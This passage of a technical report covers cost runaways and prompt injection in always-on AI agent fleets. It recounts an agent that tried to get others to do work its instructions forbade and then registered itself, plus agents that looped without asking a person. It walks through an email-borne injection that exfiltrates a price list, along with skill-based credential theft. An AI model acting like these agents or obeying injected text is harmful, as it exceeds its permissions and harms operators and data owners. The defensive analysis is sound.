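Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) comes closer to estimating how common the problem is. The consultancy surveyed people who manage technology spending at large companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It reports that at 97% of these companies an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity, and that at 36% such a session had materially affected the budget or operations. Only 32% had automatic breakers to stop repeated steps and retries.

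The 97% figure is too broad to measure cost runaway, since it includes useful sessions that cost more than expected. The 36% figure is a better measure, but it relies on respondents' judgment of what was material, and Cognizant sells services to companies that deploy AI. Cognizant also reports that 72% of organisations exceeded their AI budgets, but acknowledges that this doesn't show runaway agents were the cause. The survey makes it likely that costly runaways are a familiar problem in large companies, but it can't be used to estimate how many agent runs end in one.

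### The $6,531 scan of a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the routing technology of the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes a request posted there on May 9, 2026, by an account called JertLinc3522, which introduced itself as an AI agent. The agent's user wanted it to join the network and build an index of it. The agent said its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories and asked an administrator to register it instead. It also said it had a deadline because its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire the following week.

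DN42 members pointed the agent to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission. The agent later submitted a registration itself. In the members' chat, one person worried about what "fully connected" would involve, and another suspected a scam. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and faced an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second and rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. Cross estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. But most of the bill came from retries. When a deployment produced errors, the agent submitted the same template again, and each attempt created duplicate servers and load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers.

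The size of the bill is better established than the claim that retries caused it. Cross attributes the account of the retries to the operator, but misidentifies the operator as Lan Tian, who was writing as a member of the DN42 community. The operator was JertLinc. The explanation is still plausible, because repeated deployments would explain such a high bill better than a single oversized one.

The charges average $272 an hour over 24 hours. If AWS's billing data arrived a day late, as the practitioners in Wiggers's article warn, the operator could have checked it regularly and still seen almost none of the charges before the full amount had accumulated. Lan Tian's title seems to exaggerate in saying that the bill bankrupted the operator. According to Cross, AWS later reduced the amount to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations.

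Cross also writes that the agent resisted being shut down, because it continued while members of DN42 tried to distract it. But they had no authority over it, and it stopped when its operator ended the run. They may also have added to the bill, since Lan Tian's post includes sections titled "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". The oversized servers and repeated deployments did not require their help.

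### The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant, describes a more expensive case. According to Help Net Security's summary, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software services) in less than an hour. The loop resulted in about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions in progress.

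*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells Mandiant's case in more detail. A global financial company used the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted null value, the marker databases normally use for missing data. It called a formatting tool to repair the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of setting it aside or asking a person.

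This was probably more than one simple loop. The figures work out to at least four calls a second, but an agent that waits for each answer from a large model usually needs several seconds per step. Probably either several runs were active at once or many of the calls went to services other than the model. The average price was about $3.30 per call, which would buy more than 800,000 tokens at Claude Opus 5.5's input price. The agent therefore either sent very large contexts, used a more expensive model or paid for other cloud services as well. If it paid for other services, a limit on tokens alone would not have covered the whole bill.

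According to Churchill, the agent could both read and write to the company's billing databases, although its task required it at most to propose corrections. He argues that this access allowed a faulty loop to disrupt real transactions as well as waste money. With read-only access, the agent might still have made thousands of useless calls at the company's expense, but it could not have changed the records.

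A trial with one corrupted record and a tool that always failed could have exposed the loop before the agent reached the live accounts. Software engineers routinely test programs with missing and damaged data. Churchill also argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have revealed the problem, because there was no attack to find, but that is true only of tests that do nothing more than imitate attackers.

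## Spending limits and why some fail

A billing alert might have reached the company whose accounting agent ran up $50,000 in an hour, but someone would have had to read it and stop the agent within that hour. A limit that blocks further spending does not need anyone to step in. How far an agent can overspend depends on what the limit counts and when it checks.

### Alerts and step counters

An alert is the weakest control because it doesn't stop spending. It works when costs rise slowly enough for someone to respond. Suppose the trading company budgets $6,000 a month and gets an email when it has spent 80% of that. A loop that costs $1,350 a day would use up the remaining $1,200 in about 21 hours. At the accounting agent's rate, the same amount would last less than a minute and a half.

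The alert also has to reach someone who can interpret it. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint argues that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents work. Forcepoint therefore recommends separate budgets for access keys, users and teams, so that a high bill can be traced to its source.

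A step counter ends a run after a fixed number of steps, which works well when the length of a task is predictable. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, describes a support agent that makes up to nine model calls per ticket. A limit of 12 would end a loop early without interrupting ordinary work.

A limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on dollars, though. Khan recreated a retry loop from the catalogue of overruns and ran it with a budget of $0.0054, testing three models with several kinds of limit and running each combination ten times. The table shows average spending as a share of the budget. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are agent frameworks, and their counters used common settings.

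| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, recursion limit of 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM proxy, also checking after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

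The 1,395% figure depends on the budget Khan chose, since the same spending would look harmless against a larger budget. The comparison between models is more informative. Under AutoGen's four-turn limit, a run cost 28 times as much with Claude Haiku 4.5 as with GPT-4o mini, so changing the model can multiply the cost of a run even if the step limit stays the same.

An iteration limit may also never take effect. CrewAI's runs with Llama failed because the model produced malformed tool calls. CrewAI retried these calls internally and gave up before its iteration counter reached the limit.

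### Checking the cost after each call

A dollar counter adds up the cost of each response and blocks the next call once the total exceeds the limit, so it can't stop the call that crosses the limit. In Khan's tests, both checks that ran after each call let one such call through, which took spending to between 105% and 168% of the budget.

One extra call makes a large difference to a half-cent budget, but the excess is often tolerable for a fleet with normal budgets. At Claude Opus 5.5's input price, a call with a full one-million-token context costs about $4, which is 16% of a $25 limit. But if 20 agents share the limit and each has such a call in progress when total spending crosses it, the excess can reach about $80.

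Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes such a limit for a gateway, a server through which a company sends its developers' requests to Claude. The gateway compares each developer's recorded spending with a daily, weekly or monthly cap before forwarding a request, then adds the cost after the response is complete. If a developer cancels a response midway, the gateway still adds an estimated cost for the text already sent, so developers can't avoid the cap by cancelling requests.

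### Reserving money before each call

The harness can avoid the extra call by setting the money aside first. It estimates an upper bound *r* for the cost of the call:

*r* = *p*ᵢ*I* + *p*ₒ*O*

Here *I* is a deliberately high estimate of the input tokens, *O* is the maximum number of output tokens the request allows, and *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ are the prices per input and output token. If *r* exceeds the remaining budget *B*, the harness blocks the call. Otherwise it subtracts *r* from *B*, makes the call, and refunds *r* − *c* once the actual cost *c* is known.

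Suppose an agent has $1.00 left and a context of 100,000 tokens. To be safe, the harness doubles the count to 200,000, which would cost 80 cents at $4 per million. An output limit of 4,000 tokens at $20 per million adds 8 cents, so the harness reserves 88 cents. If the model writes 500 tokens and nothing is cached, the call costs 41 cents. The harness refunds 47 cents, leaving the agent with 59 cents. The next call would cost about 42 cents, but the harness blocks it because the reservation would be about 90 cents.

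As long as *r* is never smaller than *c*, the money already spent on calls plus the money still reserved cannot exceed the original budget. This guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough, the provider respects the output limit and reports usage correctly, and prices do not change during the run.

In practice, the accuracy of the estimate matters most. Khan's main version bases it on the size of the whole request, including tool descriptions and earlier messages, and never exceeded the budget. A simpler simulation of the same method underestimated requests with tools and spent 168% of the budget on Claude and 153% on Llama.

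The 0% for Claude in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the first call's estimate already exceeded the budget and the agent did nothing. Khan therefore also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with a budget of 2 cents, and the harness allowed one call and refused the second. In another 160 runs, with two models and varying amounts of randomness in their answers, no run exceeded its budget and the harness never wrongly refused a call. These runs are better evidence than Khan's many tests with randomness switched off, because repeated runs in those tests were nearly identical.

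### Parallel agents with one budget

Reservation also has to work when several agents spend at once. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 0.060 cents. Each needed one call costing 0.023 cents, so together they would spend 0.069 cents. With an ordinary shared counter, all three checks passed before any agent had recorded its spending, and the group exceeded the budget in 30 of 30 runs.

The usual fix is a lock, which combines the check and the subtraction into a single operation that only one agent can perform at a time. Khan tested a locked counter in Python and another in Rust. Both allowed one agent to proceed, refused the other two and stayed within budget in all 30 runs.

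A third design divides the money in advance, so that no sub-agent can spend another's share. It also had no overruns, but with a budget of 0.060 cents, each of the three shares was smaller than the 0.031 cents the harness had to reserve, so no sub-agent could start. With 0.100 cents, all three finished. Dividing a budget is therefore safe but wasteful when the shares are small, because a sub-agent can't use money left in another's share.

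An operator could easily miss the fault in the unlocked counter. In a further test with different budgets, the counter allowed overspending only when the three calls together cost more than the limit, so a trial with a generous budget would not have revealed the fault.

Khan's own library uses Rust's ownership rules to prevent a program from compiling if two sub-agents hold the same budget. This protects against a programmer who forgets to use a lock, but none of the 21 frameworks in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimator did as well as the library, with no overruns in 30 runs.

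These designs also assume that all the agents run in one program. A fleet spread over several machines needs a central service to track the shared balance. Microsoft's Azure gateway can limit tokens for each agent, but Bertram points out that it keeps a separate count in each region, so an agent that runs in two regions gets two budgets. He also warns against identifying agents by labels they supply themselves, since an agent could then switch budgets by changing its label.

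### What reservation costs and misses

Khan's default estimator reserved roughly four to six times the actual cost on average. A minority of calls raised that average, and the median over 5,190 calls was 2.5 times. An adaptive estimator reduced the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens beforehand brought it close to 1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or roughly one and a half to three minutes over 100 calls.

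Because of the refund, the operator doesn't pay the reserved amount, but the agent may have to stop early. In a trial with the Rust framework Rig, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks, and the harness refused the other 18 because the remaining money, about a fifth of the budget, was too little to cover another reservation. When four sub-agents shared the same amount, they stayed within it and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. The money went to whichever sub-agent asked first, regardless of which task was most important.

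Reasoning models weaken the guarantee because they generate intermediate text before answering, and providers charge for it even when they do not return it. Khan estimates that this hidden text is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and says the ordinary output limit does not cover it, so an estimate based on that limit can be far too low. Operators can set the provider's separate limit on reasoning and include the full cost of reasoning up to that limit in the reservation.

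Incorrect usage reports are harder to deal with, because every counter outside the provider relies on them. Khan found four reports of missing or wrong usage data involving the framework Pydantic AI. In a simulation where the provider reported half of the real usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the budget. When it reported only a fifth of the real usage, every session exceeded the budget, by an average of 138%.

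Correcting the balance against the true bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%, though 593 sessions still went over. Operators usually can't do this because the bill isn't available that quickly. They can instead compare daily totals with the invoice data and leave a margin for the difference.

### Loop detectors, breakers and timers

A spending cap stops a runaway only after the money is gone. Other controls try to recognise one earlier.

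Loop detection compares an agent's recent tool calls and ends the run after, say, the third identical one. It misses loops in which the model varies its attempts. Comparing the results instead catches more of these loops, but also stops agents that are waiting for something, such as one that checks every hour whether a shipment has arrived and may correctly receive "not yet" ten times.

A circuit breaker blocks a tool for a while after a set number of consecutive failures, then allows one trial call and restores access if that call succeeds. With a limit of five failures, a breaker on the accounting agent's formatting tool could have ended the repeated attempts to repair the corrupted value. But if the agent had processed healthy records between attempts, each success would have reset the count. If it had failed five times in a row, the breaker would have blocked the tool for healthy records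 too. Counting failures separately for each record avoids both problems. A breaker that counts failures still won't block a tool that works correctly but contributes nothing to the task.

Retry budgets limit retries to a share of normal traffic. At 10%, a thousand requests allow a hundred retries in total, even when several layers of software are retrying, as long as they all share one budget. The budget doesn't limit repetition by the model itself, because each new tool call counts as an ordinary request and so increases the number of retries allowed.

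A wall-clock limit ends a run after a fixed time, whatever the agent is doing. It catches tool calls that never return, which a step counter misses because the step never finishes. But it limits cost only loosely, since ten minutes of the accounting agent's loop would still have cost about $8,300. Any servers the agent has rented keep running after the agent stops, so they need their own expiry time.

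Per-run limits don't cap an always-on fleet's total spending, because they reset with each run. If the trading company allows $1 for each of its 960 daily heartbeats, the fleet can spend $960 a day without any run exceeding its limit. The company also needs limits per agent and per day.

### Which provider caps stop spending

A cap enforced by the provider is the strongest kind, because a faulty harness or a second program using the same key cannot get around it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let requests continue, from hard limits, which make further requests fail. A monthly limit becomes hard only when the customer turns on enforcement.

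Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. Customers can also set lower limits, and those in the highest tier have good reason to, because $200,000 is too high to protect most fleets. Custom contracts have no standard cap.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a spending cap on one eligible service within one project, and budgets that only send alerts. Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a monthly limit for each workspace.

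| Provider | What stops | What can still cost money | When access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from the organisation or project | A small amount of usage before the limit takes effect | Next month, or after the customer raises or removes the limit |
| Anthropic | Requests from the organisation or workspace | With a limit on the default workspace only, Managed Agents sessions and some other usage | Next month, or after the customer raises or removes its own limit, or obtains a higher tier cap |
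| Google Cloud | New use of the selected service in one project | Requests in progress, running servers and storage | Next month, or up to an hour after someone lifts the cap |

Google enforces its caps with cost estimates based on list prices, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in billing reports. According to IT Brief UK, Google intends to enforce caps on AI services within minutes. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that the separate caps for Gemini API projects, launched in March 2026, have a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for anything they use in that time. PPC Land mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, a rate that would add about $100 during the delay.

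The caps in the table apply to a calendar month. A loop on the first night can therefore spend the whole month's budget and leave the fleet without a model for four weeks. Operators have to add daily limits themselves, in the harness or at a gateway.

The way a provider enforces a limit can also change. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI as saying it would reject requests once a project exceeded its monthly limit. Later, a customer wrote in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that a project with a $1 limit kept working after exceeding it, which only triggered an email. OpenAI brought hard limits back on July 22, 2026, according to the software company Torii. An operator can test a limit for about a dollar by setting it very low on a spare project and checking whether requests stop once the project exceeds it.

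The harness also has to recognise the error that a spending limit returns. OpenAI's hard limits and Anthropic's tier caps return the same numerical code, 429, as a temporary rate limit. Waiting and retrying is the right response to a rate limit, but OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that retrying does not help with a spending limit. Both providers include a more specific code in the error, which the harness can use to stop and notify someone at once.

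### When a cap causes an outage

The main objection to hard caps is that reaching one can cause an outage. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic. If one looping agent uses up the trading company's shared account limit on the tenth of the month and another agent misses a cancellation as a result, that could cost more than the loop did.

A company that sets no cap of its own can still have an outage, because its prepaid credit can run out or it can reach the provider's tier cap. The fleet then stops at a spending level nobody at the company chose. A better answer is to arrange the limits so that the smallest possible part of the fleet stops first.

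The company could allow $5 per run, $25 per agent per day and $300 per day for the whole fleet, with the provider's $6,000 monthly cap as the final limit. A loop costing $1,350 a day would reach the per-run limit in about five minutes. If the scheduler kept restarting the loop, the agent would reach its daily limit in less than half an hour. The other 19 agents would keep running. At a lower threshold, the company could also switch an agent to a cheaper model or run its routine checks less often.

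Critical work needs a reserve that other work cannot spend. With a $6,000 organisation limit, the company could cap ordinary agents at $4,800 in one project and give order cancellations and payments the remaining $1,200 in another. Together, the two project limits must not exceed the organisation's limit, or ordinary work could still use the reserve. The operator should decide which tasks count as critical, because an agent stuck in a loop may well classify its own task as critical.

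A spending limit can also cause errors if it stops an agent partway through a task. If the budget runs out after an agent pays a supplier but before it records the payment, the next run may pay again. The harness can reduce that risk by reserving enough of the budget for both steps before the agent pays.

Finally, an always-on fleet needs someone who can be reached at any hour, not just emailed, and who can see which agent spent the money and has permission to change the limit. That person also needs to know how the cap behaves. On Google Cloud, a cap that someone lifts manually does not take effect again that month unless they also increase the amount. Someone who restores service at night without fixing the loop may therefore leave the fleet without a cap until the next month.

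Sometimes the company has to choose in advance between losing service and risking unlimited spending. If the database behind Anthropic's gateway fails, the gateway by default lets requests through without checking the spending caps, but the operator can set it to refuse them. Letting requests through makes sense for agents that watch for cancelled orders. For an agent that compares prices, a few hours without service usually costs less than a night of unlimited spending.

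## How outside content takes over an agent

An outsider can misuse an agent without breaking into the operator's computers. An email may be enough, if the model treats a passage in it as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where an agent will read it instead of prompting the model directly.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

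Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A programmer can write a database query with an empty slot for the customer's name, and the database will not run anything typed there, even a valid command. A language model has no such slot, because it receives the operator's rules and a supplier's email as one sequence of text. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, compare this to a computer without process isolation, the rule that stops one program from reading another's memory. In their analysis, text in a document has the same authority for the agent as the user's instruction.

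Developers train the newest models to treat outside text as information rather than instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to OpenAI's own automated indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This training makes a model unlikely to obey injected instructions, but nothing in the model blocks the remaining cases.

An agent also can't ignore every request it finds in its mail. If a supplier asks the trading company to send returns to a different warehouse, the company probably wants its agent to comply. A fraudster could request the same change in the same words. The difference is whether the operator would approve, and the email does not contain that information.

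The harm comes from the agent's permissions. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission gave the compiler the name of the billing file in that directory as the place to save its output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent with a mailbox and a payment account is in the same position. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, a researcher at the security company Ox Security says of an agent's permissions, "Attackers just have to convince it to use them."

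### From an email to an unauthorised action

Suppose one of the trading company's agents answers questions from suppliers. It can search the company's mailbox and send mail, and each new message starts a turn. A message arrives that looks like a routine question about a delivery. Further down, the sender has added a request, worded as if it came from the company, to send the confidential price list to an outside address.

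The harness places the whole message in the context, after the instruction files and tool descriptions. If the model treats the added passage as part of its task, it returns a tool call that searches the mailbox for the price list. The agent has permission to search, so the harness runs the call and appends the list to the context. The model then returns a second call that sends the list to the outside address. The mail server accepts the outgoing email because the harness logs in with the company's valid credentials. Finally, the agent answers the question about the delivery, and the turn ends normally.

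The log shows one search and two sent emails, which is normal for this agent. The attacker needed no password or malware. To notice the theft, someone would have to read the email with the price list and know that the company didn't want it sent.

The attack could have failed if the model had ignored the passage or reported it, and an agent that can write only to known suppliers could not have sent the list. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives a similar example, in which a user asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to investigate a high electricity bill. While reading old mail, Gemini finds a spoofed promotional email with hidden instructions to send details from the mailbox to an outside link.

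### Where outside content enters

Email is the easiest channel to picture, but an agent takes in text from outsiders in many other ways.

| Channel | What the outsider controls | When it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and chat | A message to an address the agent monitors | On arrival, if new messages start a turn |
| Web pages | A page, or a comment on someone else's page | When a search or a link leads there |
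| Documents | An attachment or shared file, including text too small or faint for people to see | When the agent opens the file |
| Tool results | One field in a record, such as the customer's name on an order | After a tool call |
| Tool descriptions | The text that explains to the model what a tool does | With every model call while the tool is connected |
| Skills and packages | An instruction file, program code or both | When the agent loads the skill or runs the code |
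| Other agents' messages | Whatever the outsider got the other agent to pass on | When the message arrives |

Operators can easily overlook tool descriptions because they look like part of the software. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server supplies both the tools and their descriptions. If someone else runs the server, they can change the descriptions later. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% of the MCP servers Ox Security examined ran on infrastructure controlled by the server's publisher, so customers could not verify the deployed code.

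Skills are harder to defend against than mail because an agent is supposed to follow them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so a filter cannot flag a malicious one simply because it contains instructions. A skill can also include scripts. If the agent runs a malicious script, the script acts directly with the user's permissions, and the attack no longer depends on the model misreading anything.

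Whether an agent follows instructions from other agents depends heavily on the model. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task without internet access, but they could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, followed the instructions in 52% of samples. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of samples and never followed the improper instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often agents obey each other in ordinary use.

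### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send them the private data. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. For example, an agent that reads the web and sends mail but has no access to private files has nothing secret to send.

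Data often leaves through a less obvious channel than an email tool. An agent that can open web addresses can add a customer's name to the end of one, and the site's owner can then read the name in the server logs. A system that displays images from the web may load such an address without any further decision by the model.

A fleet can have the trifecta even if no single agent does. At the trading company, one agent could read the web, another could keep the customer files and a third could write to suppliers. If they pass each other notes, an instruction from a web page can reach the agent with the files, and customer data can then reach the agent that writes to suppliers. An operator who checks each agent separately would miss this risk.

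The trifecta describes only data theft. To do other kinds of damage, an attacker just needs an agent that reads untrusted content and can take harmful actions. A hostile email can make such an agent delete files or pay a false invoice, even if the agent has no access to private data and cannot reply to the attacker.

### What being always-on changes

A person watching an agent may see it open the wrong file and stop it, but often nobody is watching an always-on agent. The agent also reads far more outside text than it would in occasional sessions, so even a rare failure has many chances to occur.

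If each hostile item succeeds with probability *p*, and the items are independent, the chance of at least one success among *n* items is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* = 0.1%, the probability that a thousand items all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance passes 50% at 693 items.

The time a fleet takes to read a thousand hostile items depends on how common they are. If the trading company's 20 agents together read 4,000 emails, pages and files a day and one in 1,000 is hostile, they take 250 days. At one in 10,000, they take almost seven years. The calculation therefore needs both a success rate and a frequency of attacks, and it assumes that the attempts are independent.

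### How often attacks succeed against current models

Much of the comparable evidence comes from the security company Gray Swan, which runs competitions where people try to hijack agents. Developers replay the successful attacks against new models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the July 2026 predecessor of Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports results on 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the same series and reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra.

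The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so OpenAI's set of attacks was probably harder. OpenAI also tested Astra with additional safeguards, whereas Anthropic tested its own models without them. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion as Sol's on Anthropic's set, it would be about 6%, still above Opus 5's. This rough adjustment suggests that the choice of attacks does not explain the whole gap.

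Replaying old attacks also favours new models, because nobody tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore ran tests with an automated attacker that improves with practice. It made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. Software that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced this to 4 scenarios. The test could still have been harder, since the attacker had practised on earlier models.

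How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the kind of work the agent does. Attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding scenarios, but in 29.7% in a browser test without extra safeguards. In the browser test, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and attackers broke 11 of 129 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. In February 2026, VentureBeat described a similar contrast for Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt against an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Operators therefore need the success rate for the kind of work their agents do.

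Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The improvement is real, but the title of The Decoder's article, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates what the test showed. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still include no vulnerable ones about one time in 20. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

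The test closest to an always-on fleet involved OpenAI's "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra and follow up on mail and messages. OpenAI sent 500 emails to each of 100 simulated agents. For each agent, 166 of the emails came from an automated attacker that had details of the agent's tools and its rules for asking permission. None of the 16,600 hostile emails succeeded, and none of the 2,638 attempts in which the attacker revised an email after each failure did either.

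This is strong evidence against a success rate of 0.1% for these attacks, which would have produced about 17 successes. But with no successes in 100 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3% per run. At that rate, at least one of 1,000 hostile emails would succeed about 17% of the time. Human testers were more successful than the automated attacker and found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures, which OpenAI addressed by changing the rules. Some known vulnerabilities remained at launch, although OpenAI says attacks on them typically needed extensive preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

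### Are the attempts independent?

Several of these tests give both the success rate of one attempt and the result of many attempts, so readers can check the formula against them. The table adds figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
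| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row because successful attempts cluster in particular scenarios. In the computer-use test, all the successful attempts against Opus 5 came from one of 14 scenarios. In each of the other 13, all 200 attempts failed.

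The 63% can still hold for a fleet. Suppose one in ten of the trading company's tasks is vulnerable, with a 1% chance of success per item, and the rest are immune. The average success rate is then 0.1%. An attacker who sends all 1,000 items to one random task has about a 10% chance of a success, because the task is probably immune. If the attacker spreads the items evenly over all the tasks, 100 reach vulnerable ones, and the chance of at least one success is again 63%. The tests in the table measure repeated attacks on a single task, but a fleet that does many kinds of work is closer to the evenly spread case.

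Attacks can also resemble one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden with two automated attack tools. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection, then tested it with unfamiliar attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers suspect that the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection contained more copies but not more kinds of attack. The test was small, but the same result appeared in three of four set-ups. If 1,000 hostile emails each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% if they are independent, but 2% if they contain only 20 different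 tricks and copies of a trick succeed or fail together.

Attackers who adapt raise the risk. If their success rate starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 250 items, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 items rises to 98%. If the operator instead learns from failed attempts and halves the rate after every 250 items, that chance falls to 37%. An attacker who finds a working trick can also use it on the rest of the fleet, because the agents share a model and often much of their instructions. Several more successes would then quickly follow the first.

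Anthropic argues that real attackers usually cannot practise on their target and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This is less reassuring for operators of OpenClaw, because anyone can install the same open-source harness, connect it to the same model and try thousands of messages in private. The attacker still has to guess the operator's instructions and permissions, but needs to send only the final message to the real fleet.

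### Attacks on OpenClaw and similar agents

Niu and colleagues tested OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw, on SafeClawArena, their benchmark of 406 hostile tasks. The benchmark runs the actual software in isolated containers and simulates only the outside Google services. Before each task, the researchers plant fake credentials with unique markers in the agent's files. They then check nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and log files, for leaked markers.

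The tasks cover malicious skills and plugins, tampering with memory or settings, credential leaks through tools and logs, and instructions hidden in documents. Across five models on three platforms, the overall attack success rate ranged from 20% to 70%. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on platforms without special protection, whichever model the agent used. A plugin is code that runs inside the harness, so the model has no opportunity to refuse.

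SeClaw, which adds security measures to a slimmed-down OpenClaw, lowered the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%. Part of the reduction came from removing features that attackers could use. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 22% on all three platforms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw against tampering and hidden instructions, so an operator can't assume a safer harness will help every model equally.

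These rates are far higher than the 0.2% for Opus 5, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the benchmark's attacks begin after the operator has installed a malicious skill or someone has altered the agent's memory. The benchmark also counts a credential that appears in a log file, even if no outsider ever sees the log. The newest models it tested date from early 2026. The results are most useful as a warning that a model's resistance to hostile text is weak evidence that the software around it is secure.

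### The skill campaigns of 2026

Attackers have already exploited agent skills on a large scale. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, and several dozen products adopted it. Marketplaces soon offered hundreds of thousands of skills. According to Li and colleagues, the major marketplaces require no security review before a skill is published.

In December 2025, researchers demonstrated that a skill could run working ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval.

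Two months later, a coordinated campaign placed credential-stealing software in at least 1,184 skills on a marketplace that Niu and colleagues identify as ClawHub, OpenClaw's official one. Another campaign ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. It collected server login keys, cloud credentials and software publishing tokens from developers' computers and from the machines that automatically build and test their code.

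The skill format suits this kind of theft. Suppose an employee at the trading company installs a skill that promises to read PDF invoices. When the next invoice arrives, the agent loads the skill and follows its instructions to run a bundled script. The script can then download more code and copy any keys the agent's account can read. If all 20 agents use the skill, the script may steal all their credentials in one morning.

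The 1.7 million installations can't be read as a count of victims, because a build machine may install the same skill many times a day and some copies may never have run. But the attackers did have real targets and collected real credentials.

### Rare attacks or unnoticed ones

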